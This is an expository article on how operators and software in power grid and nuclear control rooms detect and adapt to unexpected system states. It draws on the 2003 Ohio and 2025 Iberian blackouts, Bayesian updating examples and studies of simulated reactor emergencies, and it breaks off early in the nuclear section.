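# How human-AI operator teams in critical infrastructure adapt to unexpected system states

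## Operators, AI components and states that nobody planned for

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a society needs for its health, safety and economic life, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and air traffic control. (The European Union uses the term in about this sense, as Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*.) The people who run these systems rarely observe them directly. A grid operator may sit hundreds of kilometers from the power lines and monitor them through software that collects measurements, estimates the state of the network and raises alarms. Some of that software now also recommends actions or carries them out. On most days, the operators' understanding of the system matches the software's estimate, and both are correct. Problems arise when the system enters a state that the operators never trained for, or that lies outside the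 software's design or training data. How well they cope then depends a great deal on how quickly a person or the software corrects any mistake about the system's state.

### Inside the control room

In the power grid, sensors in the substations measure voltages, power flows and switch positions. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries these measurements to the control center and the operators' commands back out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) compares SCADA to a central nervous system because the early detection of disturbances depends on it. The measurements have gaps and small errors, and some contradict others, so a program called the state estimator computes the set of voltages and flows that fits them best. This *state estimate* feeds many of the displays and further calculations. One of those calculations, contingency analysis, removes one line or generator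 at a time from a simulated copy of the grid and reports which losses would overload other equipment. North American standards require transmission operators to run such tools as part of an assessment every 30 minutes, according to a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center. The operators decide how to handle any problems found, using written procedures that set out what to do.

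Control rooms for reactors, chemical plants, trains and aircraft have different sensors and procedures, but in all of them the software and the operator each have a *situational model*, a current account of the system's state, what caused it and how it will develop. The two models can differ, and both can be wrong about the actual system.

Very different kinds of software produce these models. An *automatic system* follows fixed rules. For example, a protective relay disconnects a line when the current exceeds a set value, and an alarm processor prints a message when a reading crosses a limit. An *AI component* infers the system's state or chooses actions by learning, probabilistic inference or search. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, makes a similar distinction between older machines, which follow predetermined rules and produce deterministic output, and AI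 systems, whose output is harder to predict and may be biased. The conventional state estimator is a borderline case. It infers a state, but it solves the same fixed equations every time and learns nothing, so it counts as an automatic system.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), whose team includes staff of the Dutch and French grid operators, judged that AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission grids was "still in its infancy". Even so, many are considering AI because the operator's job increasingly demands attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning, according to a white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association.

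In its most limited role, an AI component gives a person information or options, and the person decides and acts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster. A component can also prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this arrangement for restoring service after an outage, where a wrong step can do major harm. Finally, a component can act alone and call in a person when it can't resolve a problem. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite such a design for the grid by Antoine Marot and others, in which the software sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in its actions is low.

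A *handover* passes a decision or control from software to a person, or back. Under plain supervision, a person has to notice that something is wrong. When the software is designed to request help instead, the handover depends on its confidence score dropping at the right moment. If the score stays high in a state the software has never encountered, no handover happens.

### Rare faults and unexpected states

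An *unexpected system state* is a condition of the plant or network that is absent from the operators' training and procedures, from the software's design or training data, or from both. The definition does not depend on how often the condition occurs. A region might lose its largest generator only about once in twenty years, but this is a foreseen fault because the contingency program simulates it every half hour, the procedures cover it and crews practice it. Two everyday faults, however, can combine into a state that no one has ever simulated, and the same combination could happen again a week later.

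It matters whether an unexpected state is missing from the software's model, the operators' knowledge or both. If it is missing only from the software's model, an experienced operator may recognize what is happening and overrule the display. If it is missing only from the operators' knowledge, the software may be right but look wrong to them, which is also dangerous. If it is missing from both, the team starts without a correct explanation.

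Operators can fail to recognize a state even though their training covered it. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) describes an experiment in which Casner and colleagues gave airline pilots abnormal events inside a training scenario. The pilots quickly recognized the events and carried out the solutions. When similar events came up in a different context, they failed to recognize them or to recall the right response. Their learning was apparently tied to the training setting, so "absent from the operators' training" in the definition has to mean absent from what the training lets people recognize.

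For software, Sharma and Pursiainen put the boundary at "statistically representable uncertainty", meaning variation that past data and probability models can describe. This includes the error in tomorrow's wind forecast but often excludes a cascade of failures across connected networks. They expect AI systems that meet such a cascade to fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Xu is more hopeful, and lists some ability to adapt to unpredictable environments among the features that distinguish AI systems from older automation. Neither position rests on a test in a working control room. Sharma and Pursiainen argue from the crisis literature and from AI systems' dependence on past data, while Xu concedes that the technology did not yet fully deliver the features on his list. Whether any given AI component copes with novelty better than a relay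 does, or only fails less predictably, is therefore an open question.

### Situation awareness, alone and shared

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who divided it into three levels in 1988. On a power grid, level one is noticing that the flow on a line reads zero. Level two is understanding that the line has tripped and that the neighboring line now carries the load of both. Level three is projecting that the neighboring line will overheat within twenty minutes if the evening peak arrives on time, which an operator can fail to do even after noticing every relevant reading.

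The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This figure leaves out studies that looked for the link and didn't find it, so it doesn't show how common those were.

Rankin and colleagues complain instead that investigators who write that a crew "lost" situation awareness make the failure sound like inattention, when situation awareness is a state of knowledge. People look where they expect to find something, so a crew can attend closely to the wrong instruments because its current explanation makes them the sensible ones to watch. The complaint is fair, and it is compatible with Endsley's levels, which describe what a good situational model contains, not how a person gets from a bad model to a good one.

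With several people in the room, the three levels apply to each of them, but not to the same content. Endsley's test for a team is whether every member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. *Shared* situation awareness concerns only the overlap. The dispatcher who reroutes power and the field crew that is about to touch a line must agree on whether that line is live; the dispatcher has no need to know which tools the crew brought along. (Researchers dispute whether teammates need the same picture at all or merely compatible ones, the question behind *Is it really better to share*.)

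The same idea applies to software. A *shared situational model* consists of the parts of each teammate's situational model that must agree for people and software to act together. According to the National Academies' committee, such models have to cover the task, who is currently doing which part of it, the condition of the other teammates, and one's own limits. An AI component may therefore need to track its own performance so that it can alert a person to step in, though the committee does not mean anything like consciousness by this. The committee also expects frequent mismatches, since people and AI systems take in different inputs and interpret them through different models. For example, an operator may get a phone call about smoke at a substation while the software has only the voltage there, which is still normal.

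A mismatch between the operator's and the software's assessments of the system at least gives someone a reason to check. When both assessments contain the same error, no mismatch prompts a check, and the correction has to come from outside.

### Updating, and what it cannot do

*Updating* means changing one's confidence in explanations already under consideration as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says how much to change it. For an explanation A and evidence E,

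P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E).

P(A) is the prior, the confidence in A before the evidence. P(E | A) is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is true. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, found by multiplying the prior of each explanation on the list by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then adding the products. The result, P(A | E), is the posterior.

In an invented case, the level reading for a chemical tank is falling while the flow meter on the outlet pipe reads zero. The operator considers two explanations. Either liquid is leaving through the outlet as usual and the flow meter has stuck, or the tank level is steady and the level sensor is drifting.

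| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal draw-off, stuck flow meter | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.79 |
| B: drifting level sensor | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.024 | 1.00 |

The operator should now put 0.79 on A. This conclusion is less safe than it sounds, because the third column shows that the evidence was unlikely under both explanations. A is ahead only because its prior probability was so much higher. The posteriors always add up to one because Bayes' rule divides all the confidence among the listed explanations, even when the correct one is missing.

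Suppose the true cause is a third one, C, in which a cooler tube has cracked and liquid is escaping into the cooling water. Two more signs arrive, independent of the first and each exactly as improbable under A and under B as the first was. The probability of B rises to 0.57 after the second sign, overtaking A, and to 0.87 after the third. An operator who does the arithmetic correctly is now nearly sure that a sensor is drifting, although none is. More signs of this kind would make her more confident in the wrong explanation.

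The total was 0.024 after one sign, and the probability of all three signs together, given the list, is about 0.00006. A low total is a warning that the evidence is improbable under every explanation being considered. However, a total of 0.024 will come up by chance about once in forty times even when the list is complete, and a control room gets far more than forty readings a day. Any sufficiently detailed observation, such as a meter reading to five decimal places, is also improbable, so the total has to be low compared with the usual total for such evidence to count as a warning. A single low total justifies a second look, and a run of them means that something is probably missing from the list.

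*Reframing* is adding an explanation that was not under consideration before. If C had been on the list from the start with a prior of only 0.01, taken from A, and had given each sign a probability of 0.9, its probability would have risen to 0.27 after one sign and 0.90 after two. So the operator could have been very skeptical about cracked tubes and still have found the truth quickly. Leaving C out amounted to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. But an explanation that someone invents after seeing the evidence will naturally fit that evidence, so it should be tested with a new prediction. If the tube has cracked, there should be product in the cooling water, which a sample can check.

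### How people notice surprise, and how software does

Rankin and colleagues describe surprise as a mismatch between what a person expects and what the person observes, which the person then tries to resolve. *FOCUS*, a study for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), breaks that effort into parts. People hold a "frame", roughly a story that accounts for the data, and the frame guides which data they look for. When something doesn't fit, they may elaborate the frame, question it, compare it with others, look for a new one, or reframe. They may also preserve the frame by explaining the odd data away.

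Preserving a frame is often right, since most strange readings in a plant probably do come from bad sensors. It becomes a *fixation error* when contradictory signs accumulate and the person keeps making each one fit the frame. The drifting level sensor in the tank example allows this error because drift can account for almost any change in the level reading.

In their first experiment, Sieck and colleagues gave six experienced and six novice Army information officers a series of 11 to 17 short reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia, one at a time. The reports mixed several story lines with some irrelevant messages. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which spread when refugees moved to another camp. All the officers searched for connections, even among the irrelevant messages. Over the whole project, the experts asked better questions than the novices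 about evidence that did not fit, and tried to understand the situation before considering what to do. The groups were tiny, and the officers were reading reports on paper, not controlling a plant as its condition worsened. An operator in that position may have to act before she fully understands the situation.

Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 airline pilots, who described 48 times when something in the cockpit had surprised them. Recurring difficulties included subtle cues, uncertainty about what the automated systems were doing, having several tasks to do in little time, and choosing a suitable action. The researchers treat these recollections as approximate but good for forming hypotheses. Still, the uncertainty about automation matters because it means the software's behavior can be one of the things a surprised person has to explain.

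Software detects an unexpected state only if someone has built in a check for it. A simple alarm processor compares each reading with its limits, so it raises no alarm when every reading is within limits but the combination makes no physical sense. A state estimator does better because it can measure how far the readings lie from its best fit, and a large error indicates that the readings and its model of the network disagree. But the usual response to a large error is to treat a measurement as faulty and discard it. If the fault is in the model, which might show a switch as closed when it is open in the field, the program may discard a correct reading and keep the faulty model. Operators can make a similar mistake when they explain away evidence that conflicts with their understanding of the situation.

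This problem is clearest in learned classifiers. A typical classifier gives each category from its training a score, and the scores sum to one, as in the last column of the table. It doesn't report the total. It can therefore give a category a score of 0.87 even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. Developers have to add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, and a handover triggered by low confidence is only as reliable as that test.

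When no such check exists, or the check fails along with the rest, the result can be a *silent failure*, in which software gives its users no sign that it has stopped or is wrong. If an alarm processor crashes silently, operators see no new alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong.

Operators can also miss a problem when a warning is visible. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how teams overlook problems. People tend to accept a flawed conclusion too early when the output is fluent and confident. They rely on a system too much, or abandon it after one mistake, when it communicates uncertainty poorly. After a steady stream of warnings, they learn to ignore even the important one. The evidence comes from medicine, journalism, defense and office work. It is unclear whether it applies to operators with years on the same console, although the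 problem of too many warnings is familiar from alarm lists during disturbances.

### Judging people and machines as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field of cognitive systems engineering, study people and machines as a single *joint cognitive system*, judged by what they achieve together. They would say that the system worked if an operator caught an error in the software. Older models treated the human as a simple information processor on one side of an interface, but Hollnagel and Woods wanted to know what the whole system does and why. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, traces the approach to the 1970s and early 1980s, when computers were spreading through industry and accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had shown how badly new technology could fit the people who used it.

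An analyst has to decide where the system's boundary lies. Baxter says this depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis, which is sensible but leaves a lot of room for judgment. If the system is one grid control room, a warning call from the neighboring grid is luck, but if the system includes both, the call shows it working as it should. Because the choice of boundary can turn a failure into a success, an analyst should state it before judging how the system performed.

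Xu reports the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's concern that talk of human-AI teams could lead designers to build systems over which people lose control. The joint view doesn't commit anyone to building such systems. It is a way of scoring results, and a control room is a joint cognitive system whether its software acts or only advises. However, a good joint result can hide a bad component that the operators have been quietly making up for.

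*dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), an essay on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains Woods's view of what the joint system should be able to do when its plans no longer apply. In a completely novel failure, the operators have to improvise, working out what to do and changing the system accordingly. If they do it well, the joint system functions again in conditions nobody designed it for. Woods calls this capacity to stretch *graceful extensibility*. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse when events push the system past its boundaries. Woods assumes that resources are always finite and change never stops, so every system has such boundaries and will sooner or later meet them. Planning for more contingencies is worthwhile because it moves the boundaries outward, but this is different from being able to cope beyond them.

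Stretching takes time, and it can't begin until the mismatch between the plan and the situation is detected. Meanwhile, the service depends on its *margin*: the spare time, capacity or staff that lets a system absorb a disturbance before it must respond. Someone then needs both the understanding and the authority to take actions the procedures don't cover. This gives three questions to ask about any incident. How was the state *detected*, and by whom or what? What *absorbed* the disturbance in the meantime? Who *responded*, and did a handover have to come first?

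The answers depend on one another. In the tank example, the margin is the liquid still in the tank, perhaps two hours' worth. An operator who is puzzled by the first sign and sends for a sample of the cooling water still has most of that time to find the crack and shut off the cooler. A low-level alarm would also detect the leak, but only when the margin was nearly gone.

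## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025: what the control rooms could and could not see

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, operators worked with automatic systems such as alarm processors, state estimators, protective relays and power plants that followed fixed settings. Neither event involved learned AI. They show how badly operators can misjudge their grid when the software only follows rules, which makes them the baseline for judging what an AI component adds or takes away.

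### Ohio, 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, some of them for four days. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs that afternoon from computer records, phone transcripts and interviews. FirstEnergy's own operators and a regional coordinator called MISO were both responsible for monitoring the utility's grid. The neighboring utility, AEP, had a different coordinator, PJM.

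MISO lost its overview first, at about 12:15, when its state estimator returned a solution with an unacceptably large error. A line had gone out of service, but the program's model still showed it as connected. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. But while working on the problem he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then a second line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped, so the model was wrong again and the estimator failed again.

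At 15:09 an engineer told the MISO operator that the Stuart-Atlanta line appeared to be the problem. The operator mistakenly replied that the line was in service, so the engineer spent the next twenty minutes trying to fit the measurements to a model that wrongly included it. A call to PJM at about 15:30 confirmed that the line was out. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. According to the task force, the loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because it disabled the program that could have shown MISO how precarious that grid had become.

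Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm processor stalled while handling an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the screens or the log. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A standby server took over everything, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the computer staff, who set to work without telling the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the first server, and its diagnostics listed every process as running. Alarms still weren't reaching the operators, but the computer staff didn't ask them whether any were coming in.

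Most of the remaining data were still good, and SCADA kept sending valid measurements to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have paged through their displays by hand if they had known they needed to. The control room had other signs of trouble. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines. The task force found no indication that anyone noticed the flat lines.

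Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's main 345-kilovolt lines were hitting trees that it had allowed to grow too tall.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | Alarms stop |
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm. AEP calls at 14:32 to ask about the trip; the operators have seen nothing |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line trips while carrying 44% of its rated load | No alarm |
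| 15:19 | | AEP calls again, now with confirmation from its substation. The operator sees no alarm and hence no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | From 15:35, two power plants and another control center call about disturbances |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton trips for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing one after another | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
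| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins | The operators have not cut any demand |

Any one of these line losses was an ordinary fault. The unexpected state was the combination: three major lines down in 36 minutes, no alarms, and no working contingency analysis at the coordinator. (FirstEnergy had contingency software too, but did not routinely use it.)

### Why the phone calls changed so little

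FirstEnergy's operators had good reason to doubt the first call. Suppose, with invented figures, that they put the chance that their alarms have silently failed at one in a thousand, and that one in twenty calls about a tripped line is mistaken. A call about a trip that raised no alarm must be mistaken if the alarms work, but if they have failed, even a correct call would come without an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the alarms have failed is only 2% after one such call, 29% after two independent calls, and 89% after three.

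AEP's second call wasn't independent of its first, but the calls that began at 15:35 were independent because they came from other people watching other instruments. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant described readings that were still jumping around and concluded, "I know something ain't right."

Two things kept the operators from putting this evidence together. They rarely passed clues to one another. One of them worked across the hall, and each kept a separate handwritten log, so it could easily happen that nobody had three calls in mind at once. They could also explain the calls by assuming that the trouble was on somebody else's grid, in which case the callers were right and the alarms were working. This was plausible, because disturbances do travel across an interconnected grid, but it let the operators accept each new report without doubting their screens. They still held this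 view at 15:56, when one of them said that AEP "must have lost some major stuff," even though they had already learned that two of their own lines were out.

Some of the evidence was wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported that a line had hit a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on the one they named. AEP had decided at 15:20 to treat its own relay record of the Star-South Canton trip as a "fluke". So for a while, people on both sides of the boundary were dismissing the same correct observation.

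The failure to consider that the alarms might have failed is harder to excuse. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, though never in this way. One operator even noted the loss of alarms in his log, beside the time 14:14, but the task force could not establish whether he wrote it then or afterwards.

The first remark that something was wrong with the computers came 88 minutes after the last valid alarm and 24 minutes before Sammis-Star tripped. The effective remedy was *load shedding*, deliberately cutting off some customers to relieve the lines. According to the task force's modeling, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star. Just before that loss, operators would have had to cut 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon. The company had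 no automatic scheme for this and few load breakers that it could open remotely, and its operators had never practiced such an emergency on a simulator, so even a perfect diagnosis at 15:42 might have come too late.

### Wrong, strong and silent

In 2024 Sidney Dekker and David Woods described a type of accident involving automation that is "wrong, strong, and silent". Automation is wrong in their sense when its actions would be right if its model of the world were accurate, but the actual world is different. (The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such literal-minded machines in 1950.) It is strong if it has the authority to act on its own, and silent if it gives its supervisors little sign of what it is doing or why. Their main example is a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down based on a single sensor. When the sensor was wrong, the program kept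 pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Before the first crash, pilots did not know the program existed. Two crashes killed 346 people.

When FirstEnergy's alarm processor stopped, the operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing had happened. The processor couldn't open a breaker or change a generator's output, so its failure did harm through the operators' mistaken belief. The remedy is a separate signal that tells operators when the alarm program stops, which FirstEnergy's system lacked.

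The servers also paged the computer staff three times in about 34 minutes, counting the page for the remote terminals at 14:20, but the staff didn't tell the operators that the computers they relied on were failing. After the restart at 15:08 the computer staff were misled too, because their diagnostics showed that the alarm program was running, which was true even though it had stalled.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

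In Spain, the strong kind of automation caused the damage. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage.

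The voltage on a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment and does no useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line does both. In a simplified form of the equations that Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use, a line produces a net amount of roughly

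Q = BV² − XI²,

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are constants of the line. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage, and a heavily loaded one may lower it.

The operators noticed a different problem first. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage across the peninsula swung about 0.63 times a second, driven by converter equipment in southern Spain. Between 12:19 and 12:22, whole regions of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, once every five seconds. Such swings can cause blackouts. In the blackout of August 1996 in the western United States, swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about seventy seconds (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026, *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*).

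The Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed for this situation, and it worked. They reduced Spain's exports to France, switched in 11 lines inside Spain, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that the damping ratio, which measures how fast a swing dies away and is zero for one that never does, rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and to about 4% in the second. These figures cover all the measures together, so they don't show how much the 11 lines contributed. In the team's simulations of a small textbook grid, going from two connecting lines to four raised the damping ratio from 2.4% to 6.2% under a heavy transfer, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% under a light one.

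The same measures raised the voltage, as the formula predicts. If a second, identical line shares the current of the first, each carries I/2. Together they absorb 2X(I/2)² of reactive power, half of what the single line absorbed, and produce 2BV², twice what it produced. Cutting exports also lowers I. By 12:32 the swings had subsided and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe.

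### Eighty-four seconds

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, taking 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect across several regions |
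| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a typical ratio of about one to five, the loss of 500 megawatts of output also removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The voltage rose, and relays disconnected plants as their settings required, each disconnection making the next more likely. The plant behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars, so when its protection disconnected it, the voltage rose further and set off the protection of other plants.

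Operators could lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected, some of it because operators had sensibly removed reactors to support the voltage when it dipped during the swings. A person had to decide to reconnect a reactor and then carry out the switching. The final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that regulates voltage automatically could have helped. The trips at Granada and Badajoz were only 19 seconds apart, hardly enough time to read an alarm and find the right display.

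The automatic defenses acted in time but, in a pattern Dekker and Woods describe, took the correct action for a different emergency. Both countries have schemes that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. The schemes worked as designed, but disconnecting demand also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. FirstEnergy needed to disconnect customers in 2003, when its lines were overloaded and its voltage was sagging, but doing so was not a remedy in 2025.

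Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00, after about 15.5 hours. Crews worked outward from power stations that can start without outside supply and inward from the connections to France and Morocco. Several of the restarted islands failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energize those areas from neighboring ones. Phone systems at distribution companies and power plants had also failed, and solar plants that nobody could control made the small islands hard to keep stable.

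### What the Spanish operators could not see

When the Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, which is within even the stricter European limit. Protective relays at a plant often measure the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer, and Albustami and Taha point out that control rooms generally don't display that voltage. An operator closely watching the transmission voltage could therefore have seen nothing wrong.

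Rooftop and other small solar units were even less visible. Neither the transmission system operator (TSO) nor the distribution companies could monitor or control most units below one megawatt. Data from two inverter manufacturers later showed that such units had switched off automatically as the voltage rose. In the control room, this would have looked like customers suddenly using more power. The investigators also had trouble seeing what had happened. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that some events happened in parts of the system "not fully observable from the TSO perspective". The cause of some early disconnections remains unknown because the owners had no fault records.

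The operators also had less help controlling the voltage than they could expect under the rules, because several large conventional plants delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator carried out security assessments the next morning and decided not to replace the unit for the rest of the day. Such assessments depend on how the remaining plants will actually perform.

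The official severity scale barely registers the approach to the collapse. According to a chapter of the final report reprinted by a Spanish legal blog (2026), the swings met none of the scale's criteria, and Spain's voltage exceeded the threshold for only 16 seconds, when the scale requires more than 30. The scale is for reporting incidents afterwards, so this was not an alarm failure, but it does show that the criteria were not written with a voltage emergency shorter than half a minute in mind.

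### Whether the countermeasures made things worse

The operators recognized the swings and responded correctly, but their measures also used up some of the grid's remaining margin for a rise in voltage. ENTSO-E lists the lower line loading after the measures among the contributing causes, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues write that switching in the lines worsened the overvoltage.

But the measures did not start the final rise in voltage. The voltage had settled within limits before 12:32, ten minutes after the second episode ended, and it began to climb when the renewable plants reduced their output. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (heavier spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. The panel found no single root cause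 and explicitly leaves liability to the national authorities. It doesn't call the measures a mistake in its briefing, and given what happened in 1996, leaving the swings alone would have been very risky.

The operators had seen that voltages were unsteady since the morning, and they were switching reactors to manage them. But they could not tell how close the plants' relays were to tripping. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while some plants had to stay connected only up to 435, and some had relays set lower than the rules permitted. The operators therefore had less margin than they believed, and their displays made an unacceptable side effect look acceptable.

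### Time to act

For more than an hour, a person at FirstEnergy could have changed the outcome. Accurate data about its grid were available throughout, in its own computers and at its neighbors, but no one put the data together. If the joint system includes AEP and MISO, it detected the first line trip within five minutes but never responded. The remaining lines carried the extra load for an hour, which gave operators time to act but also hid the problem.

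In both blackouts, operators could have made a difference only before the cascade began. Spain's operators detected and ended the swings within minutes. They then had about ten quiet minutes in which they could have connected more reactors, but no reading showed that they needed to hurry. Once the plants started to disconnect, no crew could have responded fast enough, however good its situational model. The task force concluded that the chance to stop the Ohio cascade by shedding load ended when Sammis-Star tripped, and within minutes the grid was breaking apart.

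Albustami and Taha ask whether a tool could have given a warning in those earlier minutes. Their program calculates, for each possible event, whether the voltage at any plant's relay would pass the relay's setting before the voltage controls could respond. In simulations, including some on a 2,000-node grid where they reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' time window, and no plant it classed as safe tripped within that window. The program uses a physical model without machine learning, unlike the AI advice considered for the Dutch grid control room. It also flags when the data on a plant are too poor for a conclusion, which guards against one kind of silent failure. But it hasn't been used in a control room, and it depends on the kinds of relay settings and measurements that were missing or wrong in Spain.

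The recommendations after both blackouts cover visibility and automatic control. In 2004 the task force tied its findings on failed alarms and monitoring tools to Recommendation 22, and those on load shedding to Recommendations 8 and 21. The Iberian panel's proposals are voluntary. Those on visibility, as Power Magazine lists them, include a real-time view of reactive reserves, more high-resolution sensors to detect and locate swings, and live information on small generators down to the level of local feeders. For automatic control, the panel recommends shunt reactors that switch themselves, power plants that respond to the voltage instead of holding a fixed ratio, and defense schemes that react to fast voltage changes as well as to falling frequency. It also asks grid operators to check the plants' protection settings.

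The two kinds of measure depend on each other. A reactor set to switch on automatically at 420 kilovolts on the transmission side would have stayed off, because the voltage there was only 417.9 kilovolts when the relay behind the Granada transformer tripped.

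## Nuclear control rooms: crews in emergencies that their procedures did not fit

FirstEnergy's operators had never practiced the kind of emergency they faced in 2003. Nuclear operators, by contrast, rehearse emergencies on simulators to keep their licenses, and when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly they follow written instructions step by step. In an unexpected system state they still have instructions to follow, but those instructions may fit a different accident.

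### The procedure's own situational model

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied this problem for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. At the two plants they visited, each step of an emergency procedure had two columns. One column gave a check and its expected result. If the crew got that result, it went on to the next step. If not, it turned to the other column, headed "Response Not Obtained", which gave either another action or a transfer to a different procedure. Together, the procedures formed a fixed decision tree, although some branches led back to earlier steps.

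Every emergency began with a procedure called E-0. If there was radiation inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, the crew moved to E-1, the procedure for a loss of coolant. The crew was then acting as if the reactor was leaking inside the containment, whether or not anyone had concluded that it was. In this sense the tree of procedures contained a model of the situation, and the crew's place in the tree corresponded to one account of what was wrong. This let crews under stress start responding before they had diagnosed the fault.

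The model changes only through the crew's answers, which come in a fixed order. E-1 had a step to check for radiation in the auxiliary building, which houses pumps and other equipment outside the containment. If radiation appeared there two minutes after the crew had passed that step, they had no reason under the rules to go back. A few criteria on a foldout page applied at all times, and a technical advisor monitored core cooling and other vital functions, but these checks were meant to detect serious deterioration and could not identify its cause.

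### Two disguised faults

Roth and colleagues ran two kinds of emergency on the training simulators at two plants, using a different version of both at each plant. Each plant supplied 11 crews of four or five licensed people, and the researchers analyzed 38 runs. The crews had alarms, meters and written procedures but no AI, so the study is a baseline, like the two blackouts.

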